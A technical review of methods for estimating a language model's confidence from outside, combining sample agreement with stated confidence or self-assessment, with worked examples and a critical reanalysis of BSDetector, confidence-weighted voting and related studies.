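# Combining sample agreement with a language model's stated confidence

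## Agreement, stated confidence and self-assessment

A large language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Confidence estimation gives each answer a number for how likely it is to be right. With a trustworthy number, a system can decide when to decline to answer, call an outside checker, route the question to a stronger model or defer to a human expert. Wang and Zhang (2026) list these uses in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. Someone who can only send questions and read replies can get such a number by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, or by asking the model how sure it is. Since 2023 researchers have combined the two methods using averages, votes, products and small fitted models.

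### What an outside user can observe

A model is a black box to anyone who sees only the text it returns. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs*, apply the term to GPT, Claude and Gemini, which customers use through an API. Fuller access could also include the model's internal activations or the probability it gave to each token. Token probabilities would provide a measure of confidence with little extra computation, but providers do not always release them. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes an error message refusing them for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. A reply in the thread reports that GPT-5.1 did return some, so access varies even among one company's models.

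A sample is one complete run of the model on a question, including any chain of thought and the final answer. Two samples can differ because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Temperature sharpens or flattens this distribution. At temperature T, each token's probability p becomes p^(1/T), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, temperature 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33, and temperature 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token.

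Agreement therefore depends on the sampling temperature as well as on the question, so an agreement of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) points out that agreement is trivially almost perfect near temperature zero. In one of the two classification tasks in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), Mistral Large's consistency across three runs fell from 0.911 at temperature 0 to 0.611 at temperature 1.5.

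Temperature zero does not guarantee identical output. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different completions. Users of reasoning models often cannot choose the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface rejects the setting for such models, while DeepSeek's accepts it but the setting has no effect. Sample agreement measured through these interfaces therefore reflects the provider's default temperature.

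### The three signals

Agreement is the share of samples that give, or support, a particular answer. If K samples give answers a₁ to a_K, the agreement for an answer a is the number of samples with aᵢ = a, divided by K. The answer a is often the majority answer among the samples, but it can also be one that the model gave earlier in a separate run. An observer computes agreement from the answers alone, without asking the model how confident it is.

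Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives for how likely its answer is to be right. The model gives it along with the answer, so one call is enough. A typical prompt asks for an answer followed by a whole number from 0 to 100. A phrase such as "I am not very sure" has to be converted to a number with a table, which might assign it 0.3. With several samples, each answer has its own number. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) average only the numbers given with the majority answer.

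In self-assessment, the user asks the model in a separate call to judge a proposed answer. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, let the model choose between correct, incorrect and not sure, scored these 1, 0 and 0.5, and averaged the scores over two follow-up questions. They had first tried a scale from 0 to 100, but the model nearly always answered above 90. The prompt in *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how models' knowledge relates to their training data, allows only correct or incorrect. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a related method called P(True), which uses the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False" instead of the verdict itself. P(True) is not a black-box method because it requires token probabilities.

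Stated confidence tends to be too high and to cluster on a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions but answered only 79% of those correctly.

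When a model's stated confidence bunches at a few values, users have few cut-offs to choose from. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that the model Qwen3-32B gave only eight distinct confidence values on SST-2, a dataset of short texts labelled by sentiment. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next possible cut-off rejected 39.7%, so a user who wanted accuracy above 98% had to reject at least that many.

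Agreement is also coarse, but because the number of samples limits the possible scores. With four samples, a majority answer can score only 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and finer steps require more samples. Four samples also take four times as much compute as a single answer, while Merdjanovska and colleagues put the figure for asking for stated confidence at 1.7 times. A reasoning model has to generate another full chain of thought for each additional sample. Agreement also cannot reveal an error when most or all of the samples give the same wrong answer.

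Models tend to assess their own answers leniently. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that, in tests on medical image questions, models acting as checkers favoured their own outputs over those of other models, and on average favoured them more when the outputs were wrong. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of questions that nobody has yet solved, reports that all the frontier models tested overrated their own answers and those of models from the same developer. OpenAI's o3 did so less than the smaller o3-mini.

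### When two answers count as the same

Counting agreement is easy when answers are option letters or numbers, because a program can extract each final answer and check for an exact match. Free text is harder because answers with different wording can mean the same thing. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) use the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris" in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* to argue for comparing meanings.

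The usual tool is a language-inference model, a small classifier that reads two statements and gives probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. One way to use it is to put two answers in the same group when each entails the other, and then to count the groups. Chen and Mueller instead gave every sample a graded mark. They computed a similarity s between the sample and the answer in question, based on whether the two contradict each other, and set r to 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The mark is

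o = 0.8s + 0.2r,

and agreement is the average mark over the samples. If the classifier gives "It's Paris" a similarity of 0.95 to "Paris", the mark is 0.76; an exact repeat with the same similarity would get 0.96. They kept the exact-match term because language-inference models can be unreliable on single-word answers, which probably seldom appear in their training data.

An alternative that takes less computation is to convert each answer into a vector and measure how close the vectors are. Wang and Zhang found that this generally separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than language inference did. They suggest that two answers can have similar vectors but still conflict on a name, date or quantity. Errors made by any matching method affect the agreement score. For example, if the method fails to recognise a paraphrase, the score falls even though the model has not changed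 its answer.

### Ranking and calibration

Researchers judge a confidence score by two standards, and a score can meet one while failing the other. The first is ranking, which requires right answers to score above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in three of the four right–wrong pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75.

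Calibration, the second standard, is how closely scores match the share of answers that are right. If a method gives ten answers a score of 0.8 and eight of them are right, it is calibrated at that score. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch over the whole scale. Answers are grouped into bins by score, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. For example, if three of six answers scored 0.9 are right (a gap of 0.4) and two of four answers scored 0.6 are right (a gap of 0.1), the ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. An ECE of zero is perfect. The result depends somewhat on the number of bins.

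The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It needs no bins, and lower is better. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 contributes 0.01, and a wrong answer with the same confidence contributes 0.81, for an average of 0.41. If both had a confidence of 0.5, the average would be 0.25. Confident errors raise the Brier score the most. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier score is lowest when the reported confidence is exactly p, so overstating or understating confidence makes it worse.

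A confidence score can be well calibrated and still be no help in deciding which answers to check. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 70% of the time, where every answer gets a score of 0.7. The ECE is then zero, but the AUROC is 0.5.

The reverse case, a high AUROC with poor calibration, misleads people more often. AUROC depends only on order, so a method that scores its right answers 0.99 and 0.98 and its wrong ones 0.97 and 0.96 has a perfect AUROC of 1, although half its answers are wrong and its average score is 0.975. Wang and Zhang tested two ways of getting stated confidence from the small model Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning. One asked for probabilities over several candidate answers, and the other converted expressions of doubt into numbers. Both averaged over repeated samples. Their AUROCs were nearly equal,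 at 0.840 and 0.846, but their ECEs were 0.079 and 0.367. A user who only wants to send the least certain answers to a human could use either method, but the second would badly mislead anyone who reads its score as a probability. Dai and Wang's numbers were bunched and inflated, yet they still gave AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88.

Coarse scores can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot the accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are rejected, then grade each method by the area under the curve. A score with few distinct values gives the curve few real points, so the grade depends on how they are joined. When Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods on four classification datasets, agreement over four samples ranked first, at 0.808, when they joined the points with straight lines, and last, at 0.683, when they used steps. They argue for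 steps because straight lines give a method credit for cut-offs that no user could choose.

### Five samples and one combined score

Suppose a model answers a question five times. It answers A four times, with stated confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and then B once, with a stated confidence of 0.6.

| Answer | Agreement | Mean stated confidence | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3.4/4 = 0.85 | 0.825 |
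| B | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The mean for A leaves out the 0.6, because that number expressed confidence in B. The last column is a combined score, one confidence number computed from agreement together with stated confidence or self-assessment. In general,

combined score = w × agreement + (1 − w) × the other signal,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Del and colleagues use 0.5 by default, as the table does. Chen and Mueller, in their weighted average of 2023, had self-assessment as the other signal. With a weight of 0.7 the score for A would be 0.815.

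How much each signal counts in a weighted average depends on its range as well as its weight. Rescaling a signal doesn't affect its own AUROC, but it can change how the average ranks questions. If agreement ranges from 0.2 to 1 across a set of questions while stated confidence stays between 0.9 and 1, agreement will largely determine the ranking even at equal weights. For example, a question with agreement 0.6 and stated confidence 0.95 averages 0.775, while one with agreement 0.8 and stated confidence 0.9 averages 0.85. The second question ranks higher even though the model stated more confidence on the first.

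For a single question, averaging 0.8 and 0.85 to get 0.825 does not in itself give a better guide than either score. Averaging can also do harm, because a signal that is mostly noise will dilute a good one. A fair test therefore needs many questions with known answers, and it must check whether the combined score separates right answers from wrong ones better than the stronger of the two signals does alone.

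## Averaging agreement with the model's verdict on its own answer

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model via Intrinsic and Extrinsic Confidence Assessment* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) proposes BSDetector, named for "bad and speculative" answers. Its score is a weighted average of sample agreement and the model's assessment of its own answer. Chen and Mueller tested it on two OpenAI models, Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and published a revised paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2024. The average beat each signal alone by a wide margin on every dataset, but it is harder to tell how much of that margin came from combining them.

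### How BSDetector computes a score

BSDetector scores the reference answer, which the model gives to the user's ordinary prompt at temperature 0. The user would have received this answer anyway, and the remaining steps only estimate how far to trust it.

The model then answers the question five more times at temperature 1, with a prompt that asks for a step-by-step explanation before the answer. Chen and Mueller added this chain of thought to get more varied samples than temperature alone would produce. They also tried inserting made-up context and assigning the model a persona, but the chain of thought worked best. The reference answer comes from the plain prompt, so the samples are generated differently from the answer they are meant to check.

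A language-inference model compares each sample with the reference answer and returns a probability p that the two contradict each other. Such classifiers can be sensitive to the order of their inputs, so the comparison runs again with the order reversed, giving p′. The similarity is

s = ½[(1 − p) + (1 − p′)].

A high s means only that the classifier found no contradiction, so two unrelated statements can also have a high s. Each sample's score is o = αs + (1 − α)r, the mixture of similarity and exact match already described, with α = 0.8. The agreement O is the average of the five scores.

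For the self-assessment S, two further calls show the model the question and the reference answer and ask for a verdict. The second is more sceptical: "Are you really sure the proposed answer is correct?" Both prompts ask for an explanation before the verdict. With marks of 1, 0.5 and 0 for correct, not sure and incorrect, the average of two verdicts can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The combined score is

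C = βO + (1 − β)S,

and Chen and Mueller set the weight β to 0.7.

The published paper recommends a larger β the more one trusts the model to assess itself, but in this formula a larger β gives self-assessment less influence. The advice was correct in the preprint, which attached its parameter to S, with a value of 0.3. The published version moved the parameter to O but kept the advice, so the formula is the one to follow.

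Suppose four samples match the reference answer exactly, with s = 0.95, and the fifth contradicts it, with s = 0.05. Each matching sample gets 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.96 and the fifth gets 0.04, so O = (4 × 0.96 + 0.04)/5 = 0.776. If the two verdicts are "correct" and "not sure", S is 0.75 and

C = 0.7 × 0.776 + 0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.77.

The value of α hardly matters in this case. At α = 0.5, O would be 0.785 and C would still round to 0.77.

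The procedure calls the model eight times: once for the reference answer, five times for the samples and twice for the verdicts. In Chen and Mueller's examples, ChatGPT correctly named the pancreas as the source of insulin and the answer scored 0.839, while its wrong answer that the two stars on Syria's flag are red scored 0.209.

### How far a verdict can move the score

With a weight of 0.7 on agreement, changing both verdicts from "incorrect" to "correct" raises the score by 0.3, as much as a rise in agreement of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. So when the model repeats a wrong answer in every sample, self-assessment can lower the score by at most 0.3, although Chen and Mueller included it partly to catch such answers.

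If all five samples repeat an answer exactly, with s = 0.95 each, then O = 0.96. If the model rates that answer incorrect both times, its score is 0.7 × 0.96 = 0.67. A second answer with about half the support, O = 0.5, scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65 if the model rates it correct both times. Someone with time to check only the lower-scoring answer would check the second and accept the first, even though the model rated the first incorrect twice.

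These two answers score equally when 0.96β = 0.5β + (1 − β), which gives β ≈ 0.685, so a weight of 0.68 would have ranked the rejected answer below the endorsed one. Neither version of the paper explains the choice of 0.7 or reports results for any other β.

Self-assessment has more effect among answers with equal agreement. A unanimous answer with O = 0.96 can score 0.672, 0.747, 0.822, 0.897 or 0.972, depending on the verdicts, while agreement alone would leave all such answers tied. Verdicts that break these ties by ranking correct answers above incorrect ones raise the AUROC, even with a small weight. On easy questions, where most answers are unanimous, breaking ties may be the main contribution of self-assessment.

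### Results on GPT-3.5

Chen and Mueller used four datasets. GSM8K and SVAMP contain grade-school arithmetic word problems, CSQA has multiple-choice commonsense questions, and TriviaQA has trivia questions with free-text answers. TriviaQA's answer key does not list every acceptable answer, so they also checked responses to its questions by hand. The AUROCs for GPT-3.5 Turbo were as follows.

| Dataset | Sampling baseline | Self-assessment | BSDetector |
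|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 |
| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 |

BSDetector's AUROC was higher than that of the better of the two signals by 0.088 (on SVAMP) to 0.186 (on CSQA). With Text-Davinci-003, it also came first on all four datasets, with AUROCs of 0.867 on GSM8K, 0.936 on SVAMP, 0.743 on CSQA and 0.828 on TriviaQA. That model's interface returned token probabilities, which allowed a further baseline, the answer's log-probability divided by its length. This baseline's AUROC never exceeded 0.708.

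Some of these gains look too large for averaging to explain. GPT-3.5's self-assessment on CSQA had an AUROC of 0.506, close to chance, and averaging it with a signal that scored 0.583 would not normally produce 0.769. The result for Text-Davinci-003 on GSM8K is even harder to explain, since the sampling baseline scored 0.614 and self-assessment 0.521, but BSDetector scored 0.867.

A simple model gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose each signal follows a bell curve with the same spread for right answers as for wrong ones, and the two signals vary independently within each group. Let z be the point where the standard normal distribution function Φ equals a signal's AUROC. The best weighted average of the two signals then has an AUROC of

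Φ(√(z₁² + z₂²)).

For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, z is about 0.41 for the sampling baseline and 0.96 for self-assessment, which gives Φ(1.04) ≈ 0.85. For Text-Davinci-003 on the same dataset, the formula gives about 0.62. Real signals that take only a few values do not follow bell curves, and two signals whose errors tend to offset each other can do better than the formula, but 0.62 is still far below 0.867.

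### What else differed from the baseline

By Chen and Mueller's description, the sampling baseline lacked BSDetector's self-assessment, chain-of-thought prompt and exact-match term. The difference between 0.660 and 0.951 on GSM8K therefore reflects the combined effect of all three.

Two of their ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, help separate the effects of these changes. One removes the chain-of-thought prompt from BSDetector. The other measures similarity with the contradiction score alone, which is the same as setting α to 1. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 beside the better single signal and the value from the formula above.

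| Dataset | Better single signal | Formula | BSDetector without chain of thought | BSDetector without exact match | Full BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.831 | 0.85 | 0.837 | 0.892 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 0.839 | 0.86 | 0.882 | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.58 | 0.665 | 0.727 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.74 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.817 |

Without the chain-of-thought prompt, the combination scores only 0.006 above self-assessment alone on GSM8K. The paper gives no margins of error, so that difference may be due to chance. On the other three datasets, the combination still beats the better of the two signals, by 0.043 on SVAMP, 0.082 on CSQA and 0.103 on TriviaQA. These comparisons still favour BSDetector somewhat, because it keeps the exact-match term that the sampling baseline lacked. No experiment removes both the chain-of-thought prompt and the exact-match term while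 keeping self-assessment.

The TriviaQA results are the best evidence that the combination itself helps. Self-assessment was somewhat informative there, with an AUROC of 0.655, and removing either of the other two components lowered AUROC by less than 0.03. On CSQA, self-assessment was almost uninformative, so most of the gain probably came from measuring agreement better.

Chen and Mueller attribute the benefit of the chain of thought to more varied samples. At least for GSM8K, the benefit may instead arise because the samples were considerably more likely to be correct than the reference answer, which was generated without a chain of thought. In their tests, GPT-3.5 answered 47% of those questions correctly with the plain prompt and 71% with a chain of thought, so a wrong reference answer would often fail to match the samples. If this is the main reason, the benefit should shrink for reasoning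 models, whose first answer already follows a long chain of thought.

Neither version of the paper compares BSDetector with agreement alone, measured with both the chain-of-thought prompt and the exact-match term. According to an appendix, the sampling baseline remained worse than BSDetector even with twice as many samples, but the cited table contains only BSDetector's own scores, with five samples and with ten. Even with the extra samples, the baseline would still have lacked the chain-of-thought prompt.

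Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, later tested BSDetector's components (exact match, non-contradiction and the three-way verdict) as separate confidence scores, alongside several other measures of agreement. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, including GSM8K, SVAMP and CSQA, and drew 15 samples per question from GPT-3.5 and from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. For Gemini on SVAMP, the best measure of agreement had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.51 for the model's verdict on its own answers. That measure grouped the samples by meaning and scored how concentrated they were in a few groups, so it is not identical to O.

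The verdict may have done badly partly because Bouchard and Chauhan asked for it only once and told the model to reply with nothing else, whereas BSDetector asks twice and has the model explain itself first. The 0.88 from samples alone is more informative, because Chen and Mueller's sampling baseline had reached 0.671 on the same dataset, with a different model and a third as many samples. The gap suggests that their baseline understated what agreement can do.

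Combining the two signals gave no advantage in a direct comparison on newer models. In Wang and Zhang's re-implementation, BSDetector had a mean AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.783 for the best method based on agreement alone.

### More samples or better matching

Increasing the number of samples from five to ten raised BSDetector's AUROC from 0.951 to 0.961 on GSM8K, from 0.927 to 0.937 on SVAMP and from 0.769 to 0.802 on CSQA. On TriviaQA it fell from 0.817 to 0.814, although Chen and Mueller write that it improved on every dataset. They judged the gains too small to justify twice as many sampling calls and kept five samples.

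The choice of similarity measure made a larger difference. They replaced the original measure with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across both. They also tried measuring how close the two answers' vectors were.

| Dataset | Jaccard | Vectors | Contradiction only | Contradiction and exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
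| GSM8K | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 0.917 | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| CSQA | 0.857 | 0.849 | 0.727 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.794 | 0.817 |

On TriviaQA, where a correct answer can take many forms, word overlap did much worse than the contradiction score, but on CSQA it beat BSDetector's own measure by 0.088. CSQA's multiple-choice answers are short and come from a fixed list, so sharing words is nearly the same as giving the same answer, while the language-inference model gets little text as input. With α at 0.8, that model's unreliable output makes up most of each sample's score. A lower α seems more sensible for multiple-choice questions, but the only other value the paper tests is 1.

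Doubling the number of samples improved the AUROC on CSQA less than switching from contradiction to word overlap did, and the switch required no extra calls to the model.

### Scoring a grader's verdicts

Chen and Mueller also applied the score to automated grading, where one model judges another's answers. GPT-4 marked 600 Text-Davinci-003 answers to TriviaQA questions as correct or incorrect. It accepted 88 of the 182 wrong answers and rejected 10 of the 418 right ones, so about 84% of its marks were right. In a second test, GPT-4 rated 600 summaries on a four-point scale from bad to excellent, and its rating matched the human one for 287 of them.

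They then computed BSDetector scores for GPT-4's marks. In effect, the score estimated whether each mark was right and did not directly measure the confidence of the model that wrote the answer. Overall accuracy rose faster when humans took over the lowest-scoring marks than when they took over marks at random. In a version without humans, the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring fifth of the marks. They repeated this 500 times on random selections of 500 items and report that the remaining marks on TriviaQA consistently reached an accuracy of 1.0.

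For that to happen, nearly all of GPT-4's 98 grading errors must have been in the lowest-scoring fifth, which implies an AUROC of at least about 0.95. The paper's best AUROC for TriviaQA answers is 0.828, so GPT-4's grading errors were apparently much easier to find than the other models' factual errors. The 500 repetitions provide less evidence than 500 independent samples would, because any two selections of 500 items from 600 share at least 400.

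### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

BSDetector can also choose among several answers. The model generates five candidates at a temperature above zero, BSDetector scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring candidate. BSDetector measures agreement for every candidate against the same five chain-of-thought samples, but the model must assess each candidate separately. In Chen and Mueller's example, a tower of 32 blocks has 4 blue blocks, twice as many yellow, and the rest red. Asked for the number of red blocks, ChatGPT answered 24 (score 0.137), 16 (0.406) and 20 (0.929), so the correct answer, 20, scored highest.

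For GPT-3.5, they compared the accuracy of the selected answers with that of a single answer at temperature 0, using a plain prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt.

| Dataset | Plain, single answer | Plain, selected | Chain of thought, single answer | Chain of thought, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47% | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| SVAMP | 75% | 82% | 78% | 83% |
| CSQA | 72% | 73% | 74% | 76% |
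| TriviaQA | 73% | 76% | 75% | 79% |

The rise from 47% to 70% on GSM8K is by far the largest, but a single chain-of-thought answer already reached 71%. Even with the plain prompt, selection measured agreement against chain-of-thought samples, so it favoured the plain answers that those samples supported. When the candidates also used a chain of thought, selection added two percentage points. SVAMP is better evidence for the method, because selecting among plain answers reached 82%, four points above a single chain-of-thought answer.

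Selection also works only if at least one candidate is right. In the preprint, Text-Davinci-003 with the plain prompt improved only from 12.5% to 16.8% on GSM8K. A model that weak at arithmetic will often produce five wrong candidates.

Chen and Mueller estimate that selecting an answer takes ten times the computation of generating one. The five candidates and five shared samples already account for ten calls, so this figure seems to leave out the follow-up questions, which could add as many as ten more. Taking the most common answer among the five chain-of-thought samples would have been simpler, with only five calls and no self-assessment, but neither version of the paper reports the accuracy of this method.

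## Votes weighted by stated confidence

An average like BSDetector's requires someone to choose how much each signal counts. A confidence-weighted vote avoids that choice. Each sample votes for its own answer, and its stated confidence sets the size of the vote. The answer with the largest total wins, and its score is its share of all the confidence stated:

score of a = (sum of the confidences stated with a) / (sum of all the stated confidences).

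In the earlier five-sample example, the confidences stated with A add up to 3.4 and the single B adds 0.6, so A wins with a score of 3.4/4.0 = 0.85. This equals A's mean stated confidence only by coincidence. If the model had stated 0.9 for B, A's score would have been 3.4/4.3, or 0.79, but its mean stated confidence would still have been 0.85.

A weighted vote can overturn a majority. Suppose three samples answer A with a confidence of 0.6 each and two answer B with 0.95 each. A leads by three votes to two, but B has the larger total confidence, 1.9 against 1.8, and wins with a score of 0.51.

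The vote therefore both chooses an answer and scores it, and it can improve either one alone. Choosing correct answers more often raises accuracy, but the vote can also raise AUROC or lower calibration error by improving the scores, even if every answer stays the same. Most studies of weighted voting measure only accuracy.

### How the share differs from an average

The share can also be written as

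agreement × (mean confidence of the samples that give a / mean confidence of all samples).

In the first example, the score for A is 0.8 × 0.85/0.8 = 0.85. Stated confidence affects the score only through the ratio of the two means, so halving every stated confidence on a question doesn't change the score. If the stated confidence is the same in every sample, the ratio is 1 and the score is plain agreement.

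If every sample gives the same answer, the score is 1 however low the stated confidence is. For example, five samples that all answer A get a score of 1 whether each has a stated confidence of 0.3 or 0.95. An equal average of agreement and stated confidence would give 0.65 in the first case and 0.975 in the second. The weighted vote therefore cannot flag a unanimous wrong answer, but an average can if the stated confidence is low.

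The ratio also limits how often the weighted vote can change an answer. The minority's mean confidence must be more than 1.5 times the majority's to overturn a majority of three to two. If a model always states a confidence between 0.8 and 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1.25, so the weights cannot overturn a majority of three to two or nine to seven. They can only break ties and reverse narrower leads, such as eight to seven.

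Drawing more samples does not remove this dependence on the ratio. *CITE* (2026), a paper on statistical guarantees for voting, defines the target of a weighted vote as the answer with the largest expected confidence per sample, which is the probability of sampling it multiplied by its mean stated confidence. Weighting can reduce the number of samples needed to identify that answer if it widens the answer's lead over its closest rival without shrinking the answer's own total too much.

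### Early tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xiong, Hu and colleagues tested the vote as a confidence score in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023, published at ICLR 2024). They evaluated GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2 on eight datasets of arithmetic, commonsense, symbolic reasoning, law and business ethics. They compared ways to combine samples only on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with five samples per question.

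They call the weighted vote Avg-Conf and compare it with plain agreement and with a method of their own, Pair-Rank. For Pair-Rank, the model lists its best few guesses in order, with a probability for each. The method ignores those probabilities, which tend to be too high, and uses only the order. It finds the set of probabilities P that best fits all the lists, assuming that answer u comes before answer v with probability

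P(u) / (P(u) + P(v)).

If only A and B appear and A comes first in four of five lists, the best fit is P(A) = 0.8. If A comes first in every list, the best fit for P(A) approaches 1, so Pair-Rank cannot flag a unanimous wrong answer either.

For GPT-4, all three methods used the prompt that asks for a list of guesses. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Dataset | Agreement | Weighted vote | Pair-Rank |
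|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.844 | 0.410 | 0.803 |
| Professional law | 0.662 | 0.680 | 0.665 |
| Date understanding | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.674 |
| Sports understanding | 0.603 | 0.648 | 0.619 |
| StrategyQA | 0.654 | 0.705 | 0.621 |
| Business ethics | 0.563 | 0.844 | 0.676 |
| Mean | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

The weighted vote had a higher AUROC than agreement on five of the six datasets, but the same mean AUROC because it fell below chance on GSM8K. The gain was large on business ethics and between 0.018 and 0.051 on the other four. Pair-Rank was clearly better calibrated, with a mean ECE of 0.069 against 0.120 for agreement. The paper gives a mean ECE of 0.148 for the weighted vote, but the six values it reports average 0.115, so it is unclear whether weighting helped or hurt GPT-4's calibration.

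The results for GPT-3.5 on five datasets were steadier. Weighting raised the mean AUROC from 0.730 to 0.745 and lowered the mean ECE from 0.187 to 0.148. Most of the AUROC gain came from StrategyQA, where AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.662, while it fell slightly on GSM8K and law. Xiong and colleagues also varied the samples by adding misleading hints to the question, such as "I think the answer should be" followed by a random answer. With those samples, weighting raised the mean AUROC only from 0.696 to 0.702. The confidence stated with a single chain-of-thought answer had a mean AUROC of 0.564, so agreement accounts for nearly all of the combined score's performance.

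Xiong and colleagues attribute the benefit to finer scores, since agreement over five samples can take only six values. This explanation can apply only to questions on which the samples disagree, because unanimous answers still all score 1. In their framework, the vote both selects the highest-scoring answer as the final answer and supplies its confidence score, so the AUROCs of two methods may be based on different answers to the same question.

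The paper recommends the weighted vote for detecting errors and Pair-Rank where the exact probability matters. The GPT-4 results support the Pair-Rank recommendation well. The recommendation of the weighted vote is harder to justify, because it did no better than agreement on average and failed badly on one dataset.

### Confidence within a question and between questions

The most thorough test of weighted voting as a way to choose answers comes from Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. Self-consistency is the standard name for sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common answer. Their version, confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), first converts each confidence c into a vote of size

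exp(c/T) / (sum of exp(c/T) over all samples).

The parameter T is separate from the sampling temperature. When T is very large, all votes are nearly equal and CISC becomes a plain vote. When T is close to zero, the most confident sample determines the answer. In the example with three samples for A at 0.6 and two for B at 0.95, A wins at T = 1 and B wins at T = 0.5. If each vote for A counts as 1, the totals for A and B are 3 to 2.84 at T = 1 and 3 to 4.03 at T = 0.5.

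The experiments used nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH, the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and the reasoning collection Big-Bench-Hard. After each answer, the researchers appended the start of a sentence rating the model's confidence, and the model filled in the number. Both kinds of vote therefore used identical answers, and each rating added only about 20 tokens of prompt and one of output.

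Two of the four confidence signals, a rating from 0 to 100 and a rating of 0 or 1, are black-box. The second is closer to a self-assessment. The other two, the length-adjusted probability of the whole response and P(True), require token probabilities. The table gives accuracy gains as percentages of the accuracy of a plain vote with the same number of samples, so a gain of 0.8% would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 70.6%.

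| Signal | Black-box | Gain, 5 samples | Gain, 10 samples | Plain votes needed to match 10 weighted | Right answer rated higher | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Yes | 0.4% | 0.2% | 11.1 | 52.2% | 0.005 |
| 0 to 100 | Yes | 0.8% | 0.4% | 14.4 | 56.1% | 0.046 |
| Response probability | No | 1.1% | 0.8% | 14.6 | 59.0% | 0.090 |
| P(True) | No | 1.6% | 1.1% | 18.6 | 62.3% | 0.030 |

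The paper's headline saving of more than 40% of samples came from P(True). With a rating from 0 to 100, the saving was 22% at five samples and 30% at ten. Even these savings correspond to very small gains in accuracy, because accuracy rises slowly once a vote has several samples. A gain of 0.4% was about as much as four extra samples would add.

The signal with the lowest calibration error, the rating of 0 or 1, was the least useful for voting. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between comparing confidence across answers to the same question and comparing it across different questions. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones right, and always states a confidence of 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't help choose among the answers to any one question, because they all have the same confidence.

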